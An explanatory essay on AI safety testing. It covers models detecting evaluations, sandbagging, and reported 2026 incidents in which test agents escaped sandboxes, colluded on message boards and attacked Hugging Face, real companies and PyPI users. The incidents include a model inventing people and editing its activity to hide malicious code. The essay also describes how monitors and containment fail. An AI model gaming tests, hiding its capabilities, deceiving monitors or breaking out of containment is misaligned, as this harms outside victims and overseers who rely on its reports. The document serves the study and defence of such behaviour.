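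Volkswagen's diesel cars are a closer precedent for AI, because a machine detected the test. In 2015, American regulators announced that the company had installed software that identified emissions tests from signs such as the car's speed and the position of its steering wheel. The software ran the pollution controls fully during tests but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides than the law allowed.

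The laboratory result was an accurate measure of the car's capability, since the car could run that cleanly, but it was useless for judging how the car ran for its owners. Researchers discovered the difference by fitting measuring equipment to cars and driving them on ordinary roads.

### Can AI systems tell a test from real use?

Joe Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell when they are being tested, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They asked nine leading models which of 1,000 transcripts, collected from 61 sources, came from tests and which came from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) report in *EvalDetectBench* that the best overall result in the 2025 study was an AUROC of 0.83, where guessing would score 0.5. For transcripts of agents using tools, the best result was 0.95.

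Li and colleagues then tried 12 models on 746 newer transcripts. They asked each model up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether somebody seemed to genuinely need the answer, and chose the questions that worked best for that model. The results ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. For each of the three companies whose models they compared over time, the newest model did best.

Some of this skill may have little to do with tests. All the models compared rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as more like real use than conversations written by other models. Among real conversations, which model wrote the conversation explained about 11% of the variation in the ratings, when it should have explained none.

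A model that can recognize a test when asked may never consider whether it is being tested while it works. Li and colleagues therefore treat their figures as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, provided the models answer honestly.

#### Awareness in the model's own words

Testers can instead search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being in a test. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) also found that reasoning about graders increased over successive training stages of OpenAI's o3. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the American level within a few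 months.

How often models write that they suspect a test depends heavily on the test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found very few such remarks in its tests. *SayDo* (2026) gives language models dangerous tasks in a simulated robot laboratory. The models wrote that they suspected a test in 19% of single-reply episodes, but in only 6% of those in which they controlled the robot step by step. They rarely mentioned that the laboratory was simulated, even though the camera images weren't photorealistic. All these rates are minimums, because a model can notice a test without writing about it.

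The rates for GPT-6 Astra are higher than those for the earlier models in the same tests:

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Earlier model |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated coding work at OpenAI | 9.6% | 2.8% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Apollo's tests of deception and sabotage, very high reasoning effort | 41.1% | 27.7% (GPT-5.5) |
| The same tests, maximum reasoning effort | 50.6% | Not reported |

In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, a rate about 200 times lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's 36 of 100. But Apollo had only three days for its tests, and Astra recognised them so often that Apollo doesn't consider the model's low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence either way.

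### What awareness does to behaviour

Some evidence suggests that models behave better when they suspect a test, but it is patchy. In *SayDo*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. But the two groups of episodes may differ in other ways. For example, an obviously dangerous request might both look like a test and be easier to refuse. In one episode, the model wrote that it was probably in a test and that the right answer might be to refuse, but then decided that the tester probably wanted it to pour the liquid, and poured it.

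Telling a model about the test in some runs and not others gives better evidence of cause and effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added a line saying it was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. With the line added, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 7% of runs, down from 34%. The older Fable 5.1 barely changed, going from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and covered only one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

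A broader experiment gave ten older or smaller models everyday dilemmas and a rule to follow. Fadelli reports in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* that the models followed the rule more often when the researchers hinted that someone might monitor the answers. The increase ranged from about 5 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model.

Anthropic looks for signs that a model knows it is being tested, both inside the model and in its words. Using its tools, the company found that Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and let this affect a real choice, in 43% of its automated behaviour tests, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company doesn't report whether the awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much. Without that information,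 readers can't correct the company's safety results for the model's awareness.

#### When models behave worse in the test

The correction could go in either direction. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, which OpenAI cited in December 2026. They compared six models' behaviour in a test of whether an agent respects warnings with their behaviour in similar situations from anonymised records of real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points.

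The models mentioned being in a test in 57% to 84% of the test runs, but many guessed wrongly what the test was for. Those that realised it was about respecting warnings succeeded 61% of the time. The success rate was only 23% among those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they took the warning for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could only roughly match the tests to real situations.

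An agent may also misbehave because it thinks nothing is at stake. The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra often considered whether its environment was simulated before carrying out supply-chain attacks. If Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that the environment is simulated, the experiment is much weaker evidence of what it would do in reality. But a model can mistake a real environment for a simulated one. OpenAI notes that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models described parts of their environment as simulated before going beyond their instructions.

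#### How far a score can mislead

Suppose an agent misbehaves 20% of the time when it thinks its situation is real and never when it thinks it is in a test. It recognises 90% of tests, and mistakes 10% of real situations for tests. It misbehaves in 20% of the tests it fails to recognise, so the tester measures a rate of 2%. In real use it correctly judges 90% of situations to be real and misbehaves in 20% of those, so the rate is 18%, nine times as high.

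The test still detects some misbehaviour because the agent doesn't always recognise that it is being tested. If it recognised 99% of tests, the tester would measure a misbehaviour rate of 0.2% and would need about 1,500 runs for a 95% chance of seeing any misbehaviour.

### Underperforming on purpose

OpenAI told Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to do badly on 400 questions from WMDP, the multiple-choice set on knowledge related to weapons. Accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. Adjusted for guessing, this would look like a drop from knowing about 80% of the answers to knowing 59%. On a set of programming tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol did no worse when told to do badly.

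Astra could also hide its underperformance from OpenAI's monitoring software when instructed to, and OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't catch such behaviour reliably. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade the monitors. They therefore show that Astra can sandbag, not that it tends to. But OpenAI can no longer argue that Astra would be caught if it did.

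Anthropic has checked whether its models sandbag without being told to. It had a model look for sandbagging or refusals in a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests of Claude Opus 4.6 and partly trained versions of it. Anthropic thought a model was unlikely to sandbag without ever mentioning it in its reasoning. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi doubts that this will stay true and expects the assumption to fail just when the danger is greatest.

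### Could a simulation fool a very capable system?

Some AI researchers have proposed keeping a powerful system permanently unsure whether it is in a simulation, to deter it from misbehaving. They would train it in a small simulation, release it into a larger one, and repeat the process until it suspected that even the real world might be a simulation too.

*What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, from the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that this wouldn't work because a smart enough AI would become very confident that it was in the real world. The real world is large and detailed enough to explain how the AI came to exist, and it contains far more computing power than the AI needs to run. It also reacts to the AI's actions in ways that are very hard to fake. If a superhuman AI trader bought shares, for example, a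 billion trades by intelligent people might follow, and no tester could invent them all convincingly.

Whether a remaining doubt would restrain it depends on the stakes. Suppose an agent gains G by misbehaving in reality and loses L by misbehaving in a test. If p is the chance it gives to the situation being real, misbehaving pays on average when:

$$p > \frac{L}{G + L}$$

Doubt about whether a situation is real deters an agent less when it has more to gain by acting. If the possible gain and loss are equal, acting is worthwhile only if the agent thinks the situation is more likely real than not. If the possible gain is nine times the loss, the agent only has to think there is more than a 10% chance that the situation is real.

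The argument is less convincing for small tasks. A system asked to fix a program sees a few files and some error messages, whether in a test or at work, and learns nothing from them about the laws of physics or the stock market, so a tester can copy that situation closely. Situations in which the system could really take control of something important are much harder to copy, and its behaviour matters most there.

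### More realistic tests

The obvious solution is to remove the clues that reveal a test. OpenAI tried this for programming work, using 54,218 real tasks that its employees had given to earlier models. It left each conversation unchanged and had Astra write the next turn, while another model simulated the tools.

To check the simulation's realism, OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 Sol the original continuation and the simulated one and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time. If it couldn't tell them apart, the figure would be 50%, so the simulation was good but not perfect. GPT-5.6 Sol is also the older model, and Astra might notice differences it missed.

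This reply assumes that testers can find the clues before the agent does, and that their tests will stay convincing. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models can look artificial to the next. The method also needs records of real work to copy, and a company with plenty of records of people fixing programs is unlikely to have many of people making pathogens.

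### Changing the incentives

A tester can also tell the agent in half the runs that a high score will lead to the system's release, and in the other half that it will lead to more restrictions. An honest agent should score about the same in both halves. If an agent scores 80% in one half and 60% in the other, it can score at least 80%, and the lower score was probably deliberate.

Equal scores are harder to interpret because the method assumes that the agent believes what the tester says about the consequences. An agent that disbelieves both statements may sandbag equally in both halves. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, which tells models what a grader prefers and records their choices, found signs of this problem. GPT-5.5 recognised the question as a test of its preferences and then chose against the grader's stated preference more often than the versions of o3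 did, though only when the information about the grader was in the user's message.

### Testing the testers

Nobody knows what a new model may be hiding, so if testers find nothing, their method may be poor. Researchers can check the method on models in which they have hidden an ability. One example is a *password-locked* model, which does badly unless its instructions contain a particular phrase. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), the default phrase was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" The researchers can use the phrase to measure what the model can do, then see whether testers who don't know the phrase get the same result.

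*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two teams. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose. The other three were honest, though two of them had odd habits, such as switching languages halfway through an answer. The second team had to work out which models were honest.

The second team first had 160 hours of work to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly, while coin tosses would get two or three right on average. It accused all three honest models of sandbagging, and the only model it declared fit for release was one of the two that were sandbagging.

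#### Training the ability out into the open

The team then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. This time it classified only two of the five correctly. But the training worked much better than that result suggests. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. The team had run out of time to try this on one of them in the relevant test.

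Some of the honest models also improved with training, so a higher score afterwards doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. This matters less to someone who only wants to know whether a model has a dangerous ability, because the score after training shows that regardless of why the earlier score was lower.

The method assumes that the testers have a correct example of the same kind of task, because training on other tasks didn't work. Taylor and colleagues took their examples from a stronger model. Testers of the world's most capable model would have no stronger model to take examples from, so they would need people who could do the task. The method also assumes that the model doesn't resist the training. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag for reasons of their own.

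Ten models, including five from a practice round, and one team of testers are too few to show how often any method succeeds. A larger contest could estimate this. For example, if a team found all 20 abilities planted in a set of models, we could be 95% confident that it would find at least 86% of others planted in the same way. A model that started sandbagging by itself might be easier to catch, because it might discuss its plan in its reasoning, or harder, because it might adapt when the testers tried to draw the ability out.

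## What if the test environment leaks?

Testers remove an AI system's usual safeguards to find out the most it can do. The sandbox then becomes the main protection for everyone outside the test. In 2026, agents in several organisations' cyber tests reached the real internet and attacked companies and people who had no part in the tests.

### Why capability tests are hard to contain

AI companies usually run *classifiers* alongside the models they sell. These programs detect and block dangerous requests or actions. Cyber testers often switch the classifiers off, because they can't tell whether a blocked attack would have worked.

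A cyber test rewards an agent for breaking into protected computers, and the agent can use the same skills to break out of its sandbox. Testers also run these tests many thousands of times, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out. If an agent had a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting out on each run, there would be a 95% chance of at least one escape in 30,000 runs.

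Testers also can't seal a sandbox completely if they want the agent to work as it would in real life. Programmers rely on *packages*, ready-made pieces of software downloaded as needed, and an agent that can't get them may fail tasks it could otherwise do. OpenAI's sandbox had an opening for packages, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents got out through that opening.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

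The agents were being tested on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a particular software flaw to retrieve a flag. Most of the trouble came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes how the company meant to isolate the agents. Each agent worked in its own container, a closed-off workspace on a computer, and OpenAI controlled the container's network access separately. To keep agents from contacting public websites for software packages, OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, a package store made by the company JFrog. Agents requested packages from Artifactory, which could fetch them from the internet.

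This kept the agents from connecting to the internet directly, but Artifactory was connected to it, so an agent that could misuse Artifactory could get online too. Many agents also shared one copy of Artifactory and one login, so one agent could leave a file there and another could find it, although OpenAI had meant them to work alone.

#### The missed warnings

Agents discovered both weaknesses during training in May. One needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note in Artifactory asking whether any other agent had it. Others found the note and began leaving their own. By 26 May, agents had used Artifactory to get onto the internet, and an OpenAI team had noticed the messages and some of the forbidden internet access.

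On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator access to Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool warned OpenAI that something was scanning its research network. The staff on call traced the activity to the ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into the network. They advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The agents were so active that Artifactory crashed on 4 July. OpenAI then found that they had taken control of it. Over the next two days, OpenAI cancelled the agents' logins, blocked the flaw they had used and built a replacement for Artifactory. This also wiped the message board. The leaders in charge of the response didn't realise how much the agents had been communicating. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July.

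On 8 July, agents got back onto the internet through Artifactory and set up a new message board. Two days later, one found login details that users of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had accidentally exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset servers, took passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. They went from access to one server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

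Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. On 16 July it announced that it had caught and contained an attack by an AI agent, but it didn't know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July, an alert about activity on OpenAI's own network prompted another investigation. The next day, OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files and made the connection. This was more than three weeks after its staff decided to let the earlier run continue.

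The agents' use of previously unknown flaws only partly explains the leak. People at OpenAI had seen the message board in May and again in June, and closing one route in July left in place the arrangement that had made it possible. OpenAI accepts that it should have acted sooner on some of the early signs.

#### Why the agents attacked

Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 used the new message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

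Many of these agents had impossible tasks, because the flaw they were supposed to exploit couldn't be exploited. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into anything. But they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts to check that they had used the intended flaw, so hundreds of them worked together on ways to fool it. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI puts more emphasis on the agents' search for solutions to copy.

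The attack didn't improve the agents' scores. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had obtained the flag. The agents could have submitted the flags they had calculated.

Impossible tasks seem to have been an important cause. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to find the board and join in.

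Some agents overcame their doubts partly because of messages from others. One agent wrote that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure without authorisation, but went ahead with the attack after another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Other agents recognised that it was wrong and refused to take part.

The outside investigation is good evidence of what the agents did, but weaker evidence of how OpenAI handled them. OpenAI chose the period the researchers studied, and excluded the incidents in training and its own response from the investigation. It could also remove confidential information from the report, although the researchers say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. The account of the missed warnings therefore comes from OpenAI.

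### Tests with the internet left on by mistake

After OpenAI announced what had happened, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs in which its models might have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that across six of those runs, its models broke into the real systems of three organisations. The two that Anthropic had managed to contact hadn't noticed the break-ins.

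These models didn't have to escape, because their machines had a working internet connection. This was the result of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that had built the tests. Anthropic told the models in their instructions that there was no connection and that everything was a simulation.

In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack an invented company that happened to share its name with a real one. It attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of customer or business data. In another run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

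In the remaining run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public store for Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used login details from it to get further into the company's systems. Early on, the model had reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet was real. It then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.

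#### Did the models believe it was a simulation?

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed. The company had restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and added clearer signs that the internet was real. The model became more likely to mention real harm but behaved much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

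The research model's decision to stop was also less reassuring than it seemed, because the model continued the attack in most of the repeats when Anthropic restarted that run. Closing the connection would have prevented all the break-ins, but these experiments suggest that telling the models the truth might not have.

Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's first search had missed the relevant records, so nobody noticed the break-in until August. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious as these four.

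EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) reports a similar problem with Meta, which confirmed that its evaluator had misconfigured a test of its Muse Spark model. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI broke into outside organisations' systems during tests with Irregular. Irregular said this was not a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action". When several AI companies rely on the same tester, one faulty setup can affect tests of all their models.

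### A test with the internet left on deliberately

AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in July in which seven models tried to solve two cyber ranges. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Since GPT-5.6 Sol's two came from a single run, Mythos 5 did something unauthorised in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. The runs weren't fully independent, though. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same task, and later agents used accounts and files it had left behind.

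In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project, meaning software whose code anyone can read and suggest changes to. It invented several people and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone questioned the change in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

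On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the system and stopped all the runs within an hour. But the unauthorised activity had begun on 25 July, four days after OpenAI told the public about the attack on Hugging Face. AISI says it had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier, weaker models and didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

| Tester | Did the tester mean to allow internet access? | How agents got online | How the tester found out |
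|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No | Exploited flaws in a shared package store | Its own alert, after Hugging Face had announced the attack |
| Anthropic, with Irregular | No | Used a connection left open by mistake | Searches of old transcripts, up to seven months later |
| AISI | Yes | Used the access it gave them | Its own alert, three days after the activity began |

The fix for a leak depends on its cause. A stronger sandbox might have stopped OpenAI's agents, but it would not have helped AISI, whose agents never tried to break out.

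### Isolation and realism

AISI could have prevented the unauthorised actions by cutting off internet access, but its tests would then have shown less about what the models could do. A real attacker can look up a newly discovered flaw, download a tool or send someone a convincing email. An agent without internet access may fail a test only because it can't do these things.

A model's failure in a sealed test is therefore less reassuring, as it is after poor elicitation. Sealing the test protects outsiders while it runs, but the tester learns less about the danger the model will pose to outsiders after release.

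Testers can recover some of the lost realism by stocking the sandbox with common software packages, saved web pages and imitation email accounts. This works well for tools they expect the agent to need. But if the agent tries a method they didn't expect, the sandbox will probably lack what it requires, and unexpected methods are the ones testers most need to discover.

Another option is to allow connections only to a short list of approved sites, but an approved site can still carry messages or harmful files. GitHub, where programmers share code, is a natural choice for the list because it has so many tools, but Mythos 5 tried to plant its malicious code there.

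Realism can also make a leak more dangerous. Testers fill a range with believable companies and websites so that the agent behaves as it would in reality. If the agent then reaches a real company, it can't tell from appearance that the company is real. The invented company in Anthropic's test had the same name as a real one. Testers can avoid that particular confusion by choosing names and addresses that nobody uses.

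How much access an agent should get depends on what the test is for. To find out whether it can exploit a certain flaw in a database program, a tester needs only the program and some tools, so a sealed sandbox barely limits the test. Testing whether it can trick employees into revealing passwords requires people. The tester can recruit volunteers to play the employees, which limits the scale of the test but avoids involving people who haven't agreed to take part.

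### What testers have changed

#### More than one barrier

Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. OpenAI had several controls, but its agents got around them through a service that the sandbox trusted. Both companies now use stronger sandboxes and assume that any one barrier may fail.

Suppose a barrier fails in 1 run in 1,000. In 30,000 runs, about 30 agents would get through. If a second barrier fails just as rarely and independently of the first, an agent gets through both in only 1 run in a million, and the chance of any escape in 30,000 runs falls to about 3%.

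The barriers are rarely fully independent. If the same password controls two of them, an agent that steals it gets through both. Once an agent has told other agents about a flaw, they don't have to find it themselves, so later runs are much riskier than the first.

OpenAI now runs high-risk tests in virtual machines, with one set of network controls around each sandbox and another around the wider group of computers. It removed Artifactory from the research environment and is isolating, restricting or replacing the other services that agents can reach. The aim is to prevent an agent that takes over one part from changing the controls on the rest.

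Separate credentials also limit the damage. OpenAI stopped giving every new run the same Artifactory login. Anthropic asks its outside testers to keep the keys that connect to its models outside the sandbox, where an agent can't read them.

#### Checks before the test

Anthropic now asks testers to check that the sandbox is sealed before every test. They should also tell the model to try to escape, with people watching closely and ideally with a second sandbox around the first. The SandboxEscapeBench tests measure how well AI models can break out of sandboxes. A failed escape attempt is reassuring only to the extent that the model tried hard and had enough time, as with any test meant to show that a model can't do something.

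Testers should also confirm that each task has a solution, since impossible tasks encourage agents to look outside the test environment. This would be hard to do for ExploitGym, because it isn't always obvious whether a flaw can be exploited. So OpenAI is also training its models to stop or ask for help when a task seems broken.

Anthropic also advises stating the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as facts, such as "You do not have internet access". If someone leaves the connection on, the instruction is still clear, but the factual statement is false and may lead the agent to conclude that whatever it finds is simulated.

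Instructions like these may help a great deal. In early experiments after the attack, OpenAI gave its agents the instructions and software that its customers' agents use, and the OpenAI agents' tendency to break into systems outside the task fell by a factor of more than 100. A tester can tell an agent which systems to leave alone and still measure how well it attacks the permitted ones, so the test loses little realism.

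#### Watching and stopping a run

Anthropic now monitors its cyber tests as they run, and AISI is introducing similar monitoring. Anthropic's monitor checks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. If it detects either, it blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. When Anthropic tried the monitor on the earlier incidents, it caught them reliably.

A monitor that relies on a model's written reasoning is easier to mislead. Anthropic tested one that would have missed the PyPI attack because it accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that the internet was simulated. Wijk and colleagues found small deceptions in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, where the agent appeared to run one command but ran another. So monitors also need evidence that the agent can't alter, such as network traffic records kept outside the sandbox.

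OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI worked this out after it knew what the agents had done, so the result may not hold for a different kind of attack.

Staff also have to act on alerts. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff correctly identified what the agents were doing but let the run continue. Under the new rules, staff who receive a severe alert can end the run themselves, and they are expected to pause it unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also building a way to stop a run automatically if nobody responds.

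The new rule makes stopping the default, which should help when staff are unsure. It will also interrupt some harmless tests, and staff who see many false alarms may start to dismiss alarms. Reviewers at Anthropic made a similar mistake when they dismissed some automatic warnings about faulty training tasks.

These measures may not be enough for more capable agents. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents. A sandbox has to withstand every method an agent tries, and the agents in these tests are getting better at finding new ones.

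### What a sandbox can't contain

Even if no agent escapes, the test questions and any model trained for the test still exist afterwards, and both can be dangerous.

#### Test questions that teach

A question about why an experiment failed can teach a reader how to make it work, especially if the answer is explained. WMDP kept its most sensitive questions private for this reason. A set of questions can also be more dangerous than any one of them, because someone could piece together a procedure from parts that look harmless.

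After getting online, some of ExploitGym's agents also learned from the published paper and code that describe the test. The code helped them cheat by calculating the flags. The paper gave them the idea that the scorer would check their method, which gave them a reason to keep attacking.

Outsiders can't look for mistakes in a secret test. One compromise is to publish a few harmless examples and let trusted experts inspect the rest. Anthropic went further and published the whole transcript of the PyPI attack so that other researchers could study it. This probably gave criminals little help, since Anthropic says the model used only basic techniques, but a transcript of a more advanced attack could serve as instructions.

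#### Training that strengthens what it reveals

Testers sometimes train a model on examples of a dangerous task to bring out an ability it may be hiding. In the sandbagging contest, a single correct answer was enough to restore a model's full performance. One example is unlikely to teach a new skill, but if a model improves gradually over thousands of examples, the tester may have taught it one.

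Either way, the tester now has a model that is more useful for the dangerous task than the original. The result may also mislead an assessor who wants to know what ordinary users could do with the original model, because those users may lack the examples or be unable to train the model.

Training can also change a model's propensities. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 faulty tasks that it could pass by cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox, attacked outside systems and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a scorer. Before this training, the model didn't behave nearly as badly. Anthropic used general training tasks rather than tasks meant to reveal a hidden ability, but a tester who rewards a model for succeeding at a dangerous task by any means could produce the same effect.

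OpenAI found signs of this in the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. During part of its training, the model increasingly probed computer systems unrelated to its tasks, and sometimes earned a reward for it. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped using the model and others derived from it. It moved the affected models' weights to restricted storage and removed the copies from their original locations. A tester who trains a model to reveal a dangerous ability has to guard the new weights just as carefully, or delete them after the test.

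## What can only real exposure show?

A simulation contains only what its designer put into it. The designer can correct some omissions, such as missing security software, once someone points them out. Others are hard to avoid in any simulation, and people have often discovered them only when something went wrong.

### What simulations leave out

#### Events nobody foresaw

In July 1989, the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart over Iowa, and the debris disabled all three of the hydraulic systems that move the aircraft's steering surfaces. The manufacturer had considered losing all three so unlikely that it had written no procedure for it. The crew found they could steer by changing the power of the two remaining engines. They crash-landed at Sioux City, and more than 180 of the 296 people on board survived.

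No simulator check before the accident could have told the airline whether its pilots could do this, because nobody had thought to include it.

#### Opponents who adapt

In Millennium Challenge, a 2002 American war game, the retired general Paul Van Riper commanded the enemy side. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so the American side couldn't intercept them, then "sank" 16 ships in a surprise attack. The organisers brought the ships back and restricted what he could do, which let the exercise continue but meant the American side no longer faced an opponent who was free to win.

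Cyber tests can include some deception. *ATOBench* (2026) compares how AI agents perform when a target returns accurate evidence and when it returns false evidence. But the tester sets up the deception beforehand, while a human defender who saw an agent ignore one piece of false evidence would plant another.

#### Real stakes and fatigue

In February 2009, a Colgan Air turboprop slowed dangerously as it approached Buffalo, New York. When the control column shook to warn of a stall, the captain pulled back instead of pushing forward. He had practised responding to this warning in a simulator, where he knew it was coming. The crash killed all 49 people on board and one on the ground. Investigators concluded that fatigue had probably impaired both pilots, but they couldn't tell how much it contributed.

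An airline could hold its simulator checks at four in the morning to reproduce some of the tiredness pilots feel on real flights, but it can't make them believe that a mistake will kill them.

#### Interactions at full scale

London's Millennium Bridge began to sway sideways when crowds walked across it on its opening day in June 2000. As the bridge moved, people adjusted their steps to keep their balance, which made it sway more. Engineers later found that the sway stayed small until about 160 people were on one section and then grew quickly, so a test with 100 walkers would not have revealed the problem.

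OpenAI's agents also behaved differently in large numbers. They began to cooperate, which a test of a single agent couldn't have revealed.

### Taking on real work in steps

Because of these gaps, several fields let the agent do the real task while someone limits the harm it can cause. They remove the limits as evidence builds up.

| | What permits the next step | What sends the agent back |
|---|---|---|
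| Airline pilots | Passing in the simulator, then on passenger flights with a training captain | Failing a check, or flying too little to stay in practice |
| Trainee doctors | Supervisors' judgment that they can cope with less supervision | Serious errors, or a case beyond their experience |
| New drugs | Tolerable side effects in a few people, then evidence of benefit in more | Serious side effects, or no benefit |
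| Automated cars | Many miles in which the safety driver rarely has to take over | A serious crash, or a loss of the regulator's trust |

Some limits on a pilot remain after the supervised flights end. In the United States, two pilots who are both new to a type of aircraft generally can't fly it together, and a new captain needs better weather to land than an experienced one.

#### Trusting a doctor to work alone

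*Entrustment Decision Making* (ten Cate, Carraccio and colleagues, 2021) proposed adding a level called "trusted" above "does", the top level of Miller's pyramid. A supervisor who has watched a trainee treat patients well still doesn't know how the trainee would handle something unexpected alone. To trust the trainee, the supervisor has to judge that the trainee has enough experience to handle it and accept the risk of being wrong. *The ingredients of a rich entrustment decision* (ten Cate and Chen, 2020) describes entrustment as including permission to act with more autonomy and less supervision.

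*Entrustment decision making in clinical training* (ten Cate, Hart and colleagues, 2016) groups the factors that affect how far a supervisor trusts a trainee to work alone under the trainee, the supervisor, the situation, the task, and the relationship between trainee and supervisor. A test score describes only the trainee. A supervisor might reasonably let the same trainee handle a case alone on a quiet afternoon but not on a busy night. Trusting a trainee too early endangers patients, while waiting too long can stop the trainee from learning to work unsupervised.

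#### Drugs and automated cars

Drug developers usually start with a few dozen healthy volunteers, then move to a few hundred patients and later to thousands. In March 2006, six healthy men in London took an experimental antibody called TGN1412, at about one five-hundredth of a dose that had seemed safe in animals. All six suffered organ failure but survived. Staff had dosed them minutes apart, so the first man's reaction came too late to protect the others. Regulators have since advised giving a risky new drug to one volunteer first and waiting before dosing the next.

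Even large trials can miss rare harms. If a side effect strikes one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has only a 26% chance of including a case. Companies and regulators therefore keep collecting reports of side effects after the drug goes on sale.

Automated cars usually start on public roads with a safety driver. In October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise hit a woman in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. The Cruise car stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, partly because it accused the company of withholding information. The state still let Cruise test with safety drivers, which returned the company to the earlier stage of testing.

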